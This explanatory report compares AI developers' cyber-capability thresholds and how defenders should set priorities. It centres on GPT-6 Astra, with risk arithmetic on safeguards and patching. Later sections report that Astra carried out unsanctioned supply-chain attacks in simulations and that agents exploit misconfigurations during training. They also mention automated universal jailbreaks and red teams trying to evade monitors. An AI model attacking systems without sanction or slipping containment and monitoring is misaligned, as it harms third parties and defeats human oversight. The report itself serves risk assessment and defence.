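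Developers and researchers use all these terms loosely. Companies usually call their cyber definitions capability thresholds, although most of them describe events in the world and contain no test score, which makes them hazard thresholds. Meta calls its definitions risk thresholds, as Jackson and colleagues point out, but they include no likelihood. In their survey, Schuett and colleagues defined a capability threshold by a model's capabilities together with adequate mitigations, and acknowledged that others mean capabilities alone. They used "red line" for a capability that is unacceptable whatever the mitigations. Because definitions of a capability threshold differ, a model with strong hacking ability and excellent safeguards could be below one in the survey's sense and well above one in OpenAI's.

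### The case for starting from risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that developers should state how much risk is too much before they decide which capabilities are too dangerous. For example, a risk threshold might be that the chance of criminals using a model to cause $1 billion of damage must not rise by more than one percentage point (these figures are invented). They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because risk is what people care about, but harder to apply reliably. They therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

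The invented developer can do this by running its risk calculation backwards. When it sells the model with safeguards, the criminals who get past them make 100 attempts a year. With the same two per cent baseline and $500,000 of damage per success, and with *s* as their success rate using the model, the developer needs

100 × (*s* − 0.02) × $500,000 ≤ $5 million

so *s* can be at most 12 per cent. The developer then asks its experts what score on the exploit tasks would give criminals that success rate. If they answer 80 per cent, that becomes the capability threshold for selling the model with these safeguards.

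With open weights, 300 groups make 1,500 attempts, and the baseline damage is $10 million:

1,500 × *s* × $500,000 − $10 million ≤ $5 million

Now *s* can be no more than two per cent, the rate at which the original groups succeeded without the model. The developer could publish the weights only if the model gave criminals no uplift. A company that had simply picked 80 per cent as a worrying score would have no reason to notice that it needed a much lower limit for open weights.

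One objection is that nobody can estimate the risk well enough. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) attributes this to a lack of historical data, the possibility of failures without precedent, and the difficulty of modelling how technology and society interact. Using the estimate indirectly does not remove this problem. In the small-business ransomware model of Murray and colleagues, the success rate for a single level of AI capability ranged from 0.4 to 15 per cent, so the invented developer's experts might be unable to say whether a given score corresponds to a success rate above or below 12 per cent. Supporters can rightly reply that a company that picks a score without an estimate is just as uncertain and has merely not recorded its uncertainty, but this does not make the derived score accurate. The calculation is more useful for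 showing that two forms of release need different limits than for setting either limit.

Another difficulty is deciding who should choose the acceptable level of risk. The Frontier Model Forum wants many parties to discuss the level before anyone sets it, while Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as ultimately the most legitimate choice. The experts in the survey strongly rejected leaving thresholds to AI companies alone, averaging −1.43 on a scale from −2 to 2, and mildly rejected leaving them to governments alone (−0.42).

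Companies also have an incentive to underestimate a risk that would delay a product. The survey's participants agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set, and even more strongly that outsiders should be able to verify them. Capability thresholds have the same weakness, because a developer can keep a score low by giving the model few attempts or poor tools. But outsiders can repeat a hacking test more easily than they can check a guess about the number of criminal groups.

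Since 2024, developers have mostly kept using capability thresholds, while researchers have pressed for a firmer link to risk. In the survey, respondents from outside the private sector tended to agree that capability thresholds should depend on risk thresholds (0.70 on average), while those from companies were nearly neutral (−0.08). Only about a fifth of respondents came from companies, so the size of the gap is uncertain. In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues argued that thresholds should be quantitative even when the numbers are uncertain, and criticised existing thresholds as weakly connected to evidence.

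### The cyber definitions

Many of the definitions mention zero-days, which are flaws that a program's maintainers do not yet know about and so have had no days to fix. They also mention hardened targets, which are systems that their owners have updated and configured to resist attack.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for cyber capability. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating entire attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model is Critical if it can develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

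OpenAI designed both levels around severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The $35 million that the hypothetical model adds with open weights is thousands of times smaller. OpenAI gives the size of the harm but not the highest probability it would accept, so this is only half of a risk threshold.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the forum GreaterWrong, calls the High definition vague and the Critical one extremely demanding. It also points out that AI could greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates their work. OpenAI's phrase about bottlenecks might cover a model that does this, but both examples OpenAI gives involve automation.

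Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) gives the definitions most other large developers were using in January 2026. Google DeepMind's definition is the shortest and the closest to a risk threshold. It applies to a model that gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks "for additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic's covers the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", with examples that include new chains of zero-day exploits and complex malware. This wording predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy. A separate Anthropic document sorts AI-enabled attacks into tiers and, according to Jackson and colleagues, takes account of their novelty, persistence and degree of automation.

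Amazon describes the attacker most precisely, as a "moderately skilled actor" such as someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking. A model reaches Amazon's threshold if it helps this person discover valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation. Meta describes three outcomes. Cyber 1 is the automated takeover of a company network protected by best practices, Cyber 2 is the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular software before defenders can fix them, and Cyber 3 is widespread economic damage from fraud. G42, a technology group from Abu Dhabi, defines its threshold broadly, covering automated attacks on "unsecured or secured targets" that could cause critical damage.

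| Definition | Attacker | Target | What counts as uplift | Evidence in the policy's wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone | Reasonably hardened systems, or flaws that matter in practice | Removing bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks | Preset test scores, expert tests, then judgement |
| OpenAI, Critical | Anyone with a goal, or the model itself | Many hardened critical systems | No comparison; the model's own ability counts | The same |
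| Google DeepMind | Not specified | Not specified | Enough help to add expected harm at severe scale | No test in the definition |
| Anthropic (January 2026) | Not specified | Not specified | Significant improvement or automation | No test in the definition |
| Amazon | Moderately skilled | High-value flaws | Material help beyond other public research or tools | No test in the definition |
| Meta, Cyber 1 and 2 | Not specified | A well-protected company network; current popular software | Much lower cost than on the black market, or a short time | Expert-level puzzles; flaws in complex real software |
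| G42 | Not specified | Secured or unsecured | No comparison | No test in the definition |

Few of the definitions describe the attacker, and those that do concentrate on people with limited skill. Microsoft is an exception, because one part of its highest level covers a model that lets a well-resourced expert carry out new and effective attacks on hardened targets. The type of attacker matters because a model that writes ordinary exploits may help a novice a great deal but add little to what a state's hacking unit can already do.

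The choice of comparison also affects how long a definition remains useful. Amazon compares a model with whatever else is public, so each rival's release makes its threshold harder to cross. OpenAI decides which categories of capability to track partly by asking whether a harm was already possible with the tools that existed at a given date, and gives 2021 as an example. With a fixed date, a model keeps its rating when competitors catch up. Suppose ten companies each release a model slightly better than the last. Amazon's comparison might show no material uplift at any step, although the tenth model is far more dangerous than anything available before the first.

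Magic, a smaller AI company, has tried to define its threshold numerically. Part of the definition is that a model cuts what a malicious expert spends on finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure by at least a factor of ten. If an expert team now spends $500,000 to find one zero-day, a model would meet this condition by lowering the cost to $50,000. The rule is clear, but applying it requires knowing what attackers spend now, which they do not publish.

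OpenAI describes the most complete procedure for weighing the evidence in a case. It sets "indicative thresholds" on automated tests in advance, follows them up with expert investigations where necessary, and gives the results to an internal Safety Advisory Group. The group applies "holistic judgment" to all the evidence, and OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its recommendations, with oversight from a committee of the board. The indicative thresholds are capability thresholds in the strict sense, but the framework gives no figures for them, so an outsider who knows a model's score may not know whether it was above the threshold.

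The companies don't share a set of tests either. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine public benchmarks that its members have cited, though the list is incomplete. Amazon, Anthropic and Meta cited CyBench. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI cited SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well a model fixes ordinary software bugs. No more than three companies cited any one benchmark on the list.

The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), from Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI, adds an early warning, a yellow line that comes before the red line marking intolerable risk. A model between the two lines needs stronger mitigations and a controlled deployment, while one past the red line should not go ahead. Technical reports in 2025 and 2026 applied the framework to leading models, and the first found that none of the models tested had crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks.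 The yellow line gives a developer time to build safeguards, provided that capabilities don't jump past both lines between two tests. The time horizons AISI measures are doubling in less than five months, so the lines would have to be far apart.

### What the companies agree on

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members' cyber thresholds had converged on two situations. In one, a model significantly helps people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks. In the other, an AI system carries out a whole attack without human intervention. Nearly every member also treats the discovery of zero-day exploits as a major step, and several mention well-protected targets.

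The forum describes this as an emerging consensus in the cybersecurity community, but its report draws on discussions among its own member companies. They agree on which situations to fear but much less on how to recognise them. The report has no shared definition of "significant" uplift or of the "state of the art" security that a hardened target should have. It also leaves open whether to measure uplift for one attacker or for a whole population. A model that helps each of 10,000 novices a little might upset the balance between attack and defence without making any one of them dangerous.

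Most of the frameworks also do not discuss the most capable attackers, such as state-backed groups, although the forum accepts that these attackers could do the greatest harm.

The forum's members take the preliminary view that a single evaluation will rarely settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. They want developers to combine several tests and to compare the model with other available resources on tasks that hold attackers back. The forum lists five such tasks: planning an attack, finding a new zero-day exploit, developing complex malware, gaining greater access within a system, and attacking a hardened target autonomously. It acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination of results is enough, so two companies that accept the whole list could still disagree about whether a model that does well on three of the five has crossed the threshold.

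### GPT-6 Astra under each definition

Applying the definitions to one model shows how much they differ. GPT-6 Astra is a good test case because OpenAI published some of the evidence for its verdict in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench. Because it might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 newer serious flaws in the same software. In that test, Astra ran its own code on the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it found and used two zero-days. In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and built an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

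Astra's success on AISI's Zero Energy range is also relevant, although nobody was defending that network and its machines lacked the latest updates.

| Definition | Evidence from Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Found and exploited new flaws in a current browser | Met |
| OpenAI, Critical | Did so in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system | Met, in OpenAI's judgement |
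| Anthropic (January 2026) | Built chains of zero-day exploits, one of the definition's examples | Almost certainly met |
| Amazon | Has the skills, but no published trial with moderately skilled users | Probably met |
| G42 | Took over a secured test network | Probably met, depending on "critical damage" |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Took over a small network without the latest updates | Not shown |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Exploited new flaws, with no figures on reliability, cost or defenders' speed | Partly shown |
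| Google DeepMind | No published estimate of added harm | No verdict possible |

OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra is reasonable but goes further than the published results. The definition of Critical refers to "many" critical systems, but the published expert tests cover one browser and one operating system. The definition also requires the model to work without human intervention, and OpenAI does not report how much its experts guided Astra. The company presumably has more evidence than it released. Publishing all of it would be dangerous while the flaws remain unfixed, so outsiders have to take part of the rating on trust.

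Applying Amazon's definition requires an inference about what users could do with the model. If Astra can find and exploit new flaws with little guidance, a user with an undergraduate's knowledge can probably get it to do so, but no published experiment confirms this. Applying Google DeepMind's definition requires an estimate of added harm, which is missing and which further hacking tests could not replace.

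The verdict under Meta's Cyber 1 depends on the state of the target. The definition gives a "fully patched" network as its example, and Zero Energy was not fully patched, so repeating the test on an updated network could change the verdict. The scenario for Cyber 2 involves flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find, so a verdict would require an estimate of how long experts would have needed to make each of Astra's discoveries. None of these tests provides evidence about Cyber 3, which concerns fraud.

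Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on the benchmark. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the model scored 42.4 per cent on ExploitGym, another test of exploit development. If a company set its capability threshold at 50 per cent, Astra would be far above it on ExploitBench but below it on ExploitGym.

Kimi K3, a weaker model, completed no exploits on ExploitBench but once took over The Last Ones, an undefended network. The takeover might meet G42's definition, which includes unsecured targets, if such an attack could cause critical damage. It would not meet the part of OpenAI's High level that covers whole attacks, which requires a reasonably hardened target.

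### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI was preparing for the High level before any of its models had reached it. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, and three months later GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent. Axios reported in December that the company would plan and evaluate as though each new model could reach High (*New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025).

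In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and treated it as High. This was a precaution, since OpenAI did not have definitive evidence that the model met the definition. It later also assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High.

On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the previous night that it could not rule out Critical capability in its model Astra. OpenAI based this conclusion on several days of internal tests and on experts' assessments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stressed that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that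 Astra might meet the threshold. On September 1, after further tests, OpenAI said it believed Astra did meet the threshold, and it released the model two days later, as its *Safety overview* (2026) describes.

In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that a rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI still used the 2025 definition of Critical to judge Astra. This makes the verdict easier to check, because the company did not change the definition after seeing the results.

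### "Cannot rule out" as a standard of proof

A developer can act when it has shown that a model has crossed a threshold, when it thinks this is likely, or when it cannot rule it out. OpenAI used the last standard for GPT-5.3-Codex and, in August, for Astra. OpenAI's framework is less strict, because it commits the company to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold.

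Ruling out a capability can take many failed attempts. Suppose a developer wants to show that its model can take over a hardened network in no more than five per cent of attempts. If the model fails all ten attempts in a test, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The developer would need 59 failures without a single success, and the result would apply only to the network and tools in the test.

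The standard makes sense when mistakes in one direction cost much more than mistakes in the other. Let *p* be the probability that a model is above the threshold, *L* the loss if the developer wrongly treats it as below, and *C* the cost of wrongly treating it as above, such as a delayed launch. Caution is the cheaper choice when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

If the loss would be $200 million and delay would cost $10 million, the developer should be cautious once the probability exceeds about five per cent. A developer that counted only its own share of the loss, say $20 million, would wait until the probability exceeded 33 per cent. OpenAI has not attached a probability to "cannot rule out", so the phrase is compatible with either figure.

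The phrase worked fairly well as a trigger for early precautions in Astra's case. OpenAI tightened its controls more than three weeks before it reached a firm verdict, and the verdict confirmed the suspicion. The phrase works less well for telling models apart. Once models pass nearly every test, a developer has little evidence to rule anything out, and every new model ends up in the same category as the last. OpenAI came close to this position in December 2025, when it began to plan as though each new model could be High. After that, the company could no longer use the label to distinguish models that needed more protection from those that needed less.

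## Choosing which mitigations come first

OpenAI has committed to stronger safeguards for models rated High or Critical, but the rating doesn't determine which safeguards to build first. A bank that reads about the same model faces a similar choice when it divides its security budget between patching, monitoring and staff training.

### Where AI cuts an attacker's costs

One way to set priorities is to start with what an attack costs the attacker. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that the main danger of advanced AI in this field is that it could make the expensive stages of an attack cheap. They began with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries. The records show what attackers tried to do with AI, such as looking up known flaws, but not whether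 the AI helped.

The researchers used these records and other attack databases to choose seven types of attack that are common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. These are phishing, malware, zero-day attacks, denial of service (flooding a service with traffic until it fails), man-in-the-middle attacks (secretly intercepting communications), SQL injection (slipping commands into a website's database) and cross-site scripting (planting code in web pages that other people visit).

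They then looked for bottlenecks. Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated what it would cost to repeat 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet and WannaCry, without AI. The researchers converted days of work into money at $500,000 a year and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10 per cent of the total cost.

| Phase | What the attacker does | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
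|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | Prepares the exploit and malware | 35.9% | 9 of 13 |
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 19.2% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives | Steals data or does damage | 17.6% | 5 |
| Exploitation | Uses the flaw | 9.8% | 4 |
| Delivery | Gets the exploit to the target | 8.3% | 4 |
| Command and control | Directs the compromised machines | 6.4% | 3 |
| Installation | Secures lasting access | 3.2% | 2 |

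The averages rest on few cases. Excluding the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign lowers the share of costs for actions on objectives from 17.6 to 11 per cent. The researchers also selected attacks with exceptionally high impact, so the costs of ordinary fraud or ransomware may be distributed differently across the stages of an attack.

The researchers gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, 50 unpublished challenges that tested skills relevant to the bottlenecks. The model could issue up to 30 commands per challenge and solved 11 of the 50. Its success rate was highest, at 40 per cent, for operational security, which means avoiding detection and hiding the attacker's identity. The rate was 30 per cent for developing malware, 11 per cent for gathering information and 6 per cent for exploiting vulnerabilities. Operational security matters mainly during installation and command and control, which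 together account for less than a tenth of an attacker's costs.

### Why the highest score may not come first

Suppose an attack costs $100,000 without AI, and that the share of tasks a model solves at each stage equals the share of the cost it removes. All figures are invented:

| Stage | Cost without AI | Model's success rate | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying the target | $20,000 | 30% | $6,000 |
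| Preparing the exploit and malware | $50,000 | 40% | $20,000 |
| Getting into the network | $15,000 | 20% | $3,000 |
| Staying hidden | $10,000 | 80% | $8,000 |
| Stealing the data | $5,000 | 50% | $2,500 |
| Whole attack | $100,000 | – | $39,500 |

Rodriguez and colleagues suggest comparing defences by the cost they impose on attackers who use AI. The model scores highest at staying hidden, but it saves the attacker more than twice as much on preparation. A company under attack can't see that preparation because it happens on the attacker's own machines, but the model's developer can block requests for exploit code. The company can make the finished exploit useless by installing a fix. The attacker would then have to pay $30,000 for a new one, even with the model's help. Better monitoring that tripled the cost of staying hidden, from $2,000 to $6,000, would add only $4,000 to the attacker's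 costs.

Cost is an incomplete guide, however, because an attack can still fail at a stage that costs the attacker little. If the company's monitoring catches half of all intruders before they steal anything, an attacker needs two attempts on average for each success. That could raise the cost of a success from $60,500 to as much as $121,000, or somewhat less if the attacker can reuse the exploit. Monitoring might then deserve to come first after all. Cost analysis shows where AI has changed the attacker's budget, but a defender also has to estimate how often each defence works and what it costs to run.

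The ranking also needs regular updates. Exploiting vulnerabilities was Gemini 2.0 Flash's weakest skill. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the Hard challenges in FrontierCyber, a test set that uses real software and hardware, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, Elite. A company that planned its defences around the 2025 scores would underestimate how much AI can help attackers exploit vulnerabilities. The cost shares probably change more slowly than the scores, so the company could keep them and update only the test results.

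### The developer's options

To keep a model from helping with an attacker's bottlenecks, the Frontier Model Forum suggests targeted safeguards, such as refusing certain requests about vulnerabilities or watching the model's output for particular patterns. Each option affects different parts of the risk calculation (attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage):

| Measure | Main effect | Main weakness |
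|---|---|---|
| Refusals and classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) | Lower the chance that an attempt succeeds | Also block some defenders, and users look for ways round them |
| Identity checks and tiered access (more capability for verified users) | Reduce the number of attackers who have the full model | Stolen accounts and dishonest customers |
| Monitoring | Reduces attempts per attacker, and sometimes damage | Usually starts to help only after misuse has begun |
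| Protection of model weights | Lowers the likelihood of theft | No effect on customers who misuse the product |
| Delay | Postpones attacks, and lowers later damage if defenders use the time | Most defenders have to wait as well |

Nearly all of these measures lower the likelihood of harm. The size of the harm depends more on the victim, for example on whether a hospital has working backups.

Protecting the weights has to come early, because a thief who copies the model escapes the filters, the identity checks and the monitoring. The order of the other measures depends partly on how they combine, and a developer that ranks each one by its effect in isolation will overvalue the later ones. In the earlier example, 200 criminal groups with free use of the exploit-writing model would add $20 million of damage a year. Suppose a filter would stop 70 per cent of the groups and identity checks would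 stop 60 per cent. The filter alone leaves $6 million of added damage and the checks alone leave $8 million, both above the developer's tolerance of $5 million. Together they leave $2.4 million if they fail independently. The filter therefore prevents $14 million of damage if the developer builds it first, but only $5.6 million if the identity checks are already in place.

### Mythos Preview and the head start for defenders

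In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview and set up Project Glasswing. According to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*, the project was meant to give some of the world's largest technology companies a head start on fixing the flaws the model could find. OpenAI expanded a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, the same month.

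Combining tiered access with delay kept the model away from most attackers and gave defenders time to lower the chance that later attacks would succeed. Starting with large technology companies makes sense because they maintain software that millions of others use, so one fix can protect many customers. The head start has to be long enough for those customers to install the fix.

Suppose a company uses the model to find a flaw on the first day and needs 60 days to write and test the fix. Its customers take another 50 days to install it, so they are safe after 110 days. If criminals obtain a comparable open-weight model after four months, the shortest lag that AISI has estimated, the customers have about ten days to spare. If they installed the fix in eight days instead, they would have about 52 days to spare. The 50-day and eight-day figures come from Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government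 Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, which reports that a central monitoring service reduced the time to fix weaknesses in the British government's systems from 50 days to eight.

The restriction did less for organisations with unmaintained software or systems they had built themselves. UK minister Liz Kendall warned business leaders that month that criminals would attack companies of every size and look for the weakest defences. AISI drew a similar lesson from its tests of Mythos Preview. According to Infosecurity Magazine, AISI recommended regular security updates, access controls, secure configuration and logging. Organisations can take all these steps without access to the model.

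To judge whether the head start worked, one would need to know how many of the flaws found by the selected companies had fixes installed before attackers had a similar tool, not just how many flaws were found.

### Limits and pauses around GPT-6 Astra

To reduce misuse, OpenAI made the public version of GPT-6 Astra refuse advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in September that only a small group of testers would have access to its full cyber capabilities.

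The other risk was that the model itself might do damage during training or testing. In August, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. It also paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28, as it explained in *Path to Astra*.

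Most of the benefit of a pause comes from the repairs the developer makes during it, because the pause itself prevents accidents only in the runs that don't take place. In the earlier example of a developer with 100,000 runs and $1 million of expected damage a year, stopping every run for two weeks would avoid about $38,000 of damage. If the developer used those weeks to halve the chance that containment fails, it would avoid $500,000 of damage every year afterwards.

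US agencies later gave similar advice. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume work. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that developers should design their controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. They should also do a structured risk assessment before starting a run, and start or resume only when their leadership is satisfied. The agencies therefore let developers decide how much risk is acceptable.

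Containment matters more for Astra than for OpenAI's earlier models. In September AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than they did. (A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or services that the target relies on.)

Monitoring also has to be fast. After the summer's incidents, the NCSC called for real-time oversight and warned against relying on detection after the fact. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy range took 15.4 hours, so a team that reviewed its logs once a day might not discover a similar attack until it was over.

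### NIST's priorities for defenders

Most organisations cannot control Astra's safeguards and can only strengthen their own systems. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), also known as NIST IR 8596, is NIST's draft guidance for them. It applies the 106 outcomes of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to three areas: protecting an organisation's own AI systems (Secure), using AI in its defences (Defend), and building resilience against attackers who use AI (Thwart).

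In each area, an outcome has a proposed priority of 1 (high), 2 (moderate) or 3 (foundational). A 3 does not mean that the outcome is unimportant, and the ratings do not reflect how hard an outcome is to achieve. Four outcomes from the part on governance show how much the ratings can differ:

| Outcome | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand legal and contractual requirements (GV.OC-03) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
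| Understand the services the organisation depends on (GV.OC-05) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Set and maintain statements of risk appetite and tolerance (GV.RM-02) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Include cyber risk in enterprise risk management (GV.RM-03) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

GV.RM-02 is the only one of the draft's first eight outcomes with top priority under Thwart. Megas and colleagues reason that organisations may need new recommendations on risk tolerance as AI-enabled attacks emerge, and they cite Rodriguez and colleagues beside this rating. They also advise organisations to reconsider their tolerance for AI risks often. In the AI RMF, risk tolerance usually belongs to the organisation that builds or uses the AI. Here it belongs to a possible victim, such as a hospital deciding how many hours it could manage without its patient records. The hospital can use its tolerance to decide how much to spend on backups, but not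 to stop a developer from releasing a model.

The ratings are not directly connected to capability tests. Megas and colleagues call the choice of priorities subjective and base it on expertise and observation, so a result like the one on Zero Energy would not change a rating until somebody revised the draft. NIST planned to follow the preliminary draft with an initial public draft in 2026, but it does not appear to have released one by early December.

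### Deciding which flaws to fix first

AI that finds flaws quickly can leave defenders with more fixes than they can install at once. In June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws rapidly and lets them defer lower-risk ones (CISA, 2026). According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, CISA said it made the change partly because AI increases the number of known flaws and shortens the time available to fix them.

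Digital Watch's *CISA updates vulnerability remediation rules* lists four criteria: whether the affected system is exposed, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of already exploited flaws, whether attackers can automate exploiting it, and how serious the technical impact would be.

Suppose an agency has two flaws that would each give an attacker full control of a machine. One is in a public web server, appears in the catalogue, and is easy to exploit with a script. The other is in a payroll system that only people inside the network can reach, and exploiting it takes a specialist several days of manual work. The four criteria put fixing the web server first, whereas technical impact alone would rank the two flaws equally.

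Capability tests are relevant to the third criterion. If a widely available model can write a working exploit for the payroll flaw, attackers no longer need the specialist. The invented laboratory's report, with exploits for 33 of 60 known flaws, would be useful to an agency as well as to the developer. As models improve, however, more flaws will meet this criterion, and it will be less useful for identifying the urgent ones. The catalogue also has a limitation, since it lists a flaw only after somebody has used it in an attack. If AI cuts the time between a flaw's discovery and the first attacks from weeks to hours, an agency that waits for the catalogue may act too late.

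The directive binds only federal civilian agencies. It does not apply to contractors, although agencies must review their contracts with those who support or operate their systems (*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, 2026). CISA has encouraged everyone else to adopt similar policies.

### The NCSC's advice to revisit risk assessments

On December 1, 2026, the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, NCSC deputy chief technology officer Peter Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. According to Help Net Security, he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. He based this partly on the security practices the NCSC commonly sees.

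Haigh's first priority was to reduce the opportunities for any capable attacker, with or without AI. He said organisations should remove systems from the internet that don't need to be there, install fixes within hours, monitor continuously, and be able to isolate and restore compromised systems. They should replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that they can't scan, patch or monitor. He acknowledged that this advice was not new but said it was newly urgent, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

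A simple calculation shows why old advice can become more urgent. Suppose attackers start writing an exploit when a software company publishes a fix, because the fix reveals the flaw. An organisation is then exposed for

days exposed = days to install the fix − days to write the exploit

or for no time at all if the result is negative. With invented times for writing the exploit, the exposure for each flaw is:

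| Time to install the fix | Exploit takes 30 days | Exploit takes one day |
|---|---|---|
| 50 days | 20 days | 49 days |
| 8 days | 0 days | 7 days |
| 12 hours | 0 days | 0 days |

When exploits took a month to develop, an organisation that installed fixes in eight days could reasonably have recorded this risk as low. If exploits take one day, the same organisation is exposed for a week per flaw, although its own systems haven't changed. Fixing everything within hours is expensive and can break working software, so smaller organisations may do better to start by taking unnecessary systems off the internet.

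Defenders can also use AI to speed up this work. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces joint work with the NCSC on how AI could help harden systems and detect threats. In a series of exercises, British government teams used advanced models to find more than 400 flaws in public-sector software and then patched them.

### Showing that the remaining risk is acceptable

Under the Manage function of the AI RMF, a developer documents the residual risk, but this documentation is only as reliable as the tests of the developer's safeguards. In February 2025, AISI proposed principles for testing safeguards against misuse, and in May 2025 it published an example safety case based on such tests. It has also tested AI companies' internal monitors by having teams try to evade them.

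In the earlier example, the developer estimated $2 million of added damage by assuming that its safeguards would stop nine criminal groups in ten. A single red team that obtains six exploits shows that the safeguards can fail, but not how many groups would get past them. Suppose the developer hires 30 separate teams with skills similar to those of real criminals, and three succeed. The observed rate is 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent Wilson interval of about 3.5 to 25.6 per cent. Multiplying by the $20 million of damage that the model would add without safeguards gives a range of $0.7 million to $5.1 million, the top of which is just over the developer's tolerance of $5 million. If it hired 60 teams and six succeeded, the upper end would be about $4 million.

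This calculation assumes the groups work separately, but criminals can share a method that works. In February 2026 AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests. It worked against some of the best-defended systems. If someone published such an input for the invented model, all 200 groups could use it. A month of unrestricted use would add about $1.5 million to the $2 million expected for the year. If the developer took six months to notice and repair the problem, the added amount would be $9 million. The estimate should therefore include the time needed to repair a failed safeguard as well as the rate at which the safeguard fails.

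A good result would still not show that $5 million was a sensible limit. But the developer can set the limit before the tests, publish it with the results and let an outsider choose the teams. Outsiders could then check whether the developer had kept to its limit, and dispute the limit if they thought it too high.

### When comparable open-weight models exist

Haigh expected open-weight models to reach cyber capabilities similar to Astra's during 2027, based on AISI's reports that they lag the frontier by four to six months. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* says such models are also much cheaper to run.

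Free models reduce the benefit of safeguards on closed models. Suppose a free model gives all 200 groups a five per cent success rate, while the developer's own model would give them six. Each group that gets past the safeguards then adds $25,000 of damage a year, compared with $100,000 when the alternative was a two per cent success rate. Stopping nine groups in ten saves $4.5 million a year instead of $18 million. The free model also raises total annual damage from the original $10 million to at least $25 million.

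Whether a safeguard is worth having depends on both the damage it prevents and the defensive work it blocks. A strict filter that stops defenders from making fixes worth $6 million a year is worthwhile if it prevents $18 million of damage, but not if it prevents $4.5 million. A developer in this position has a good reason to relax the filter for verified defenders. It has less reason to relax it for everyone, since identity checks can separate many defenders from criminals at a lower cost.

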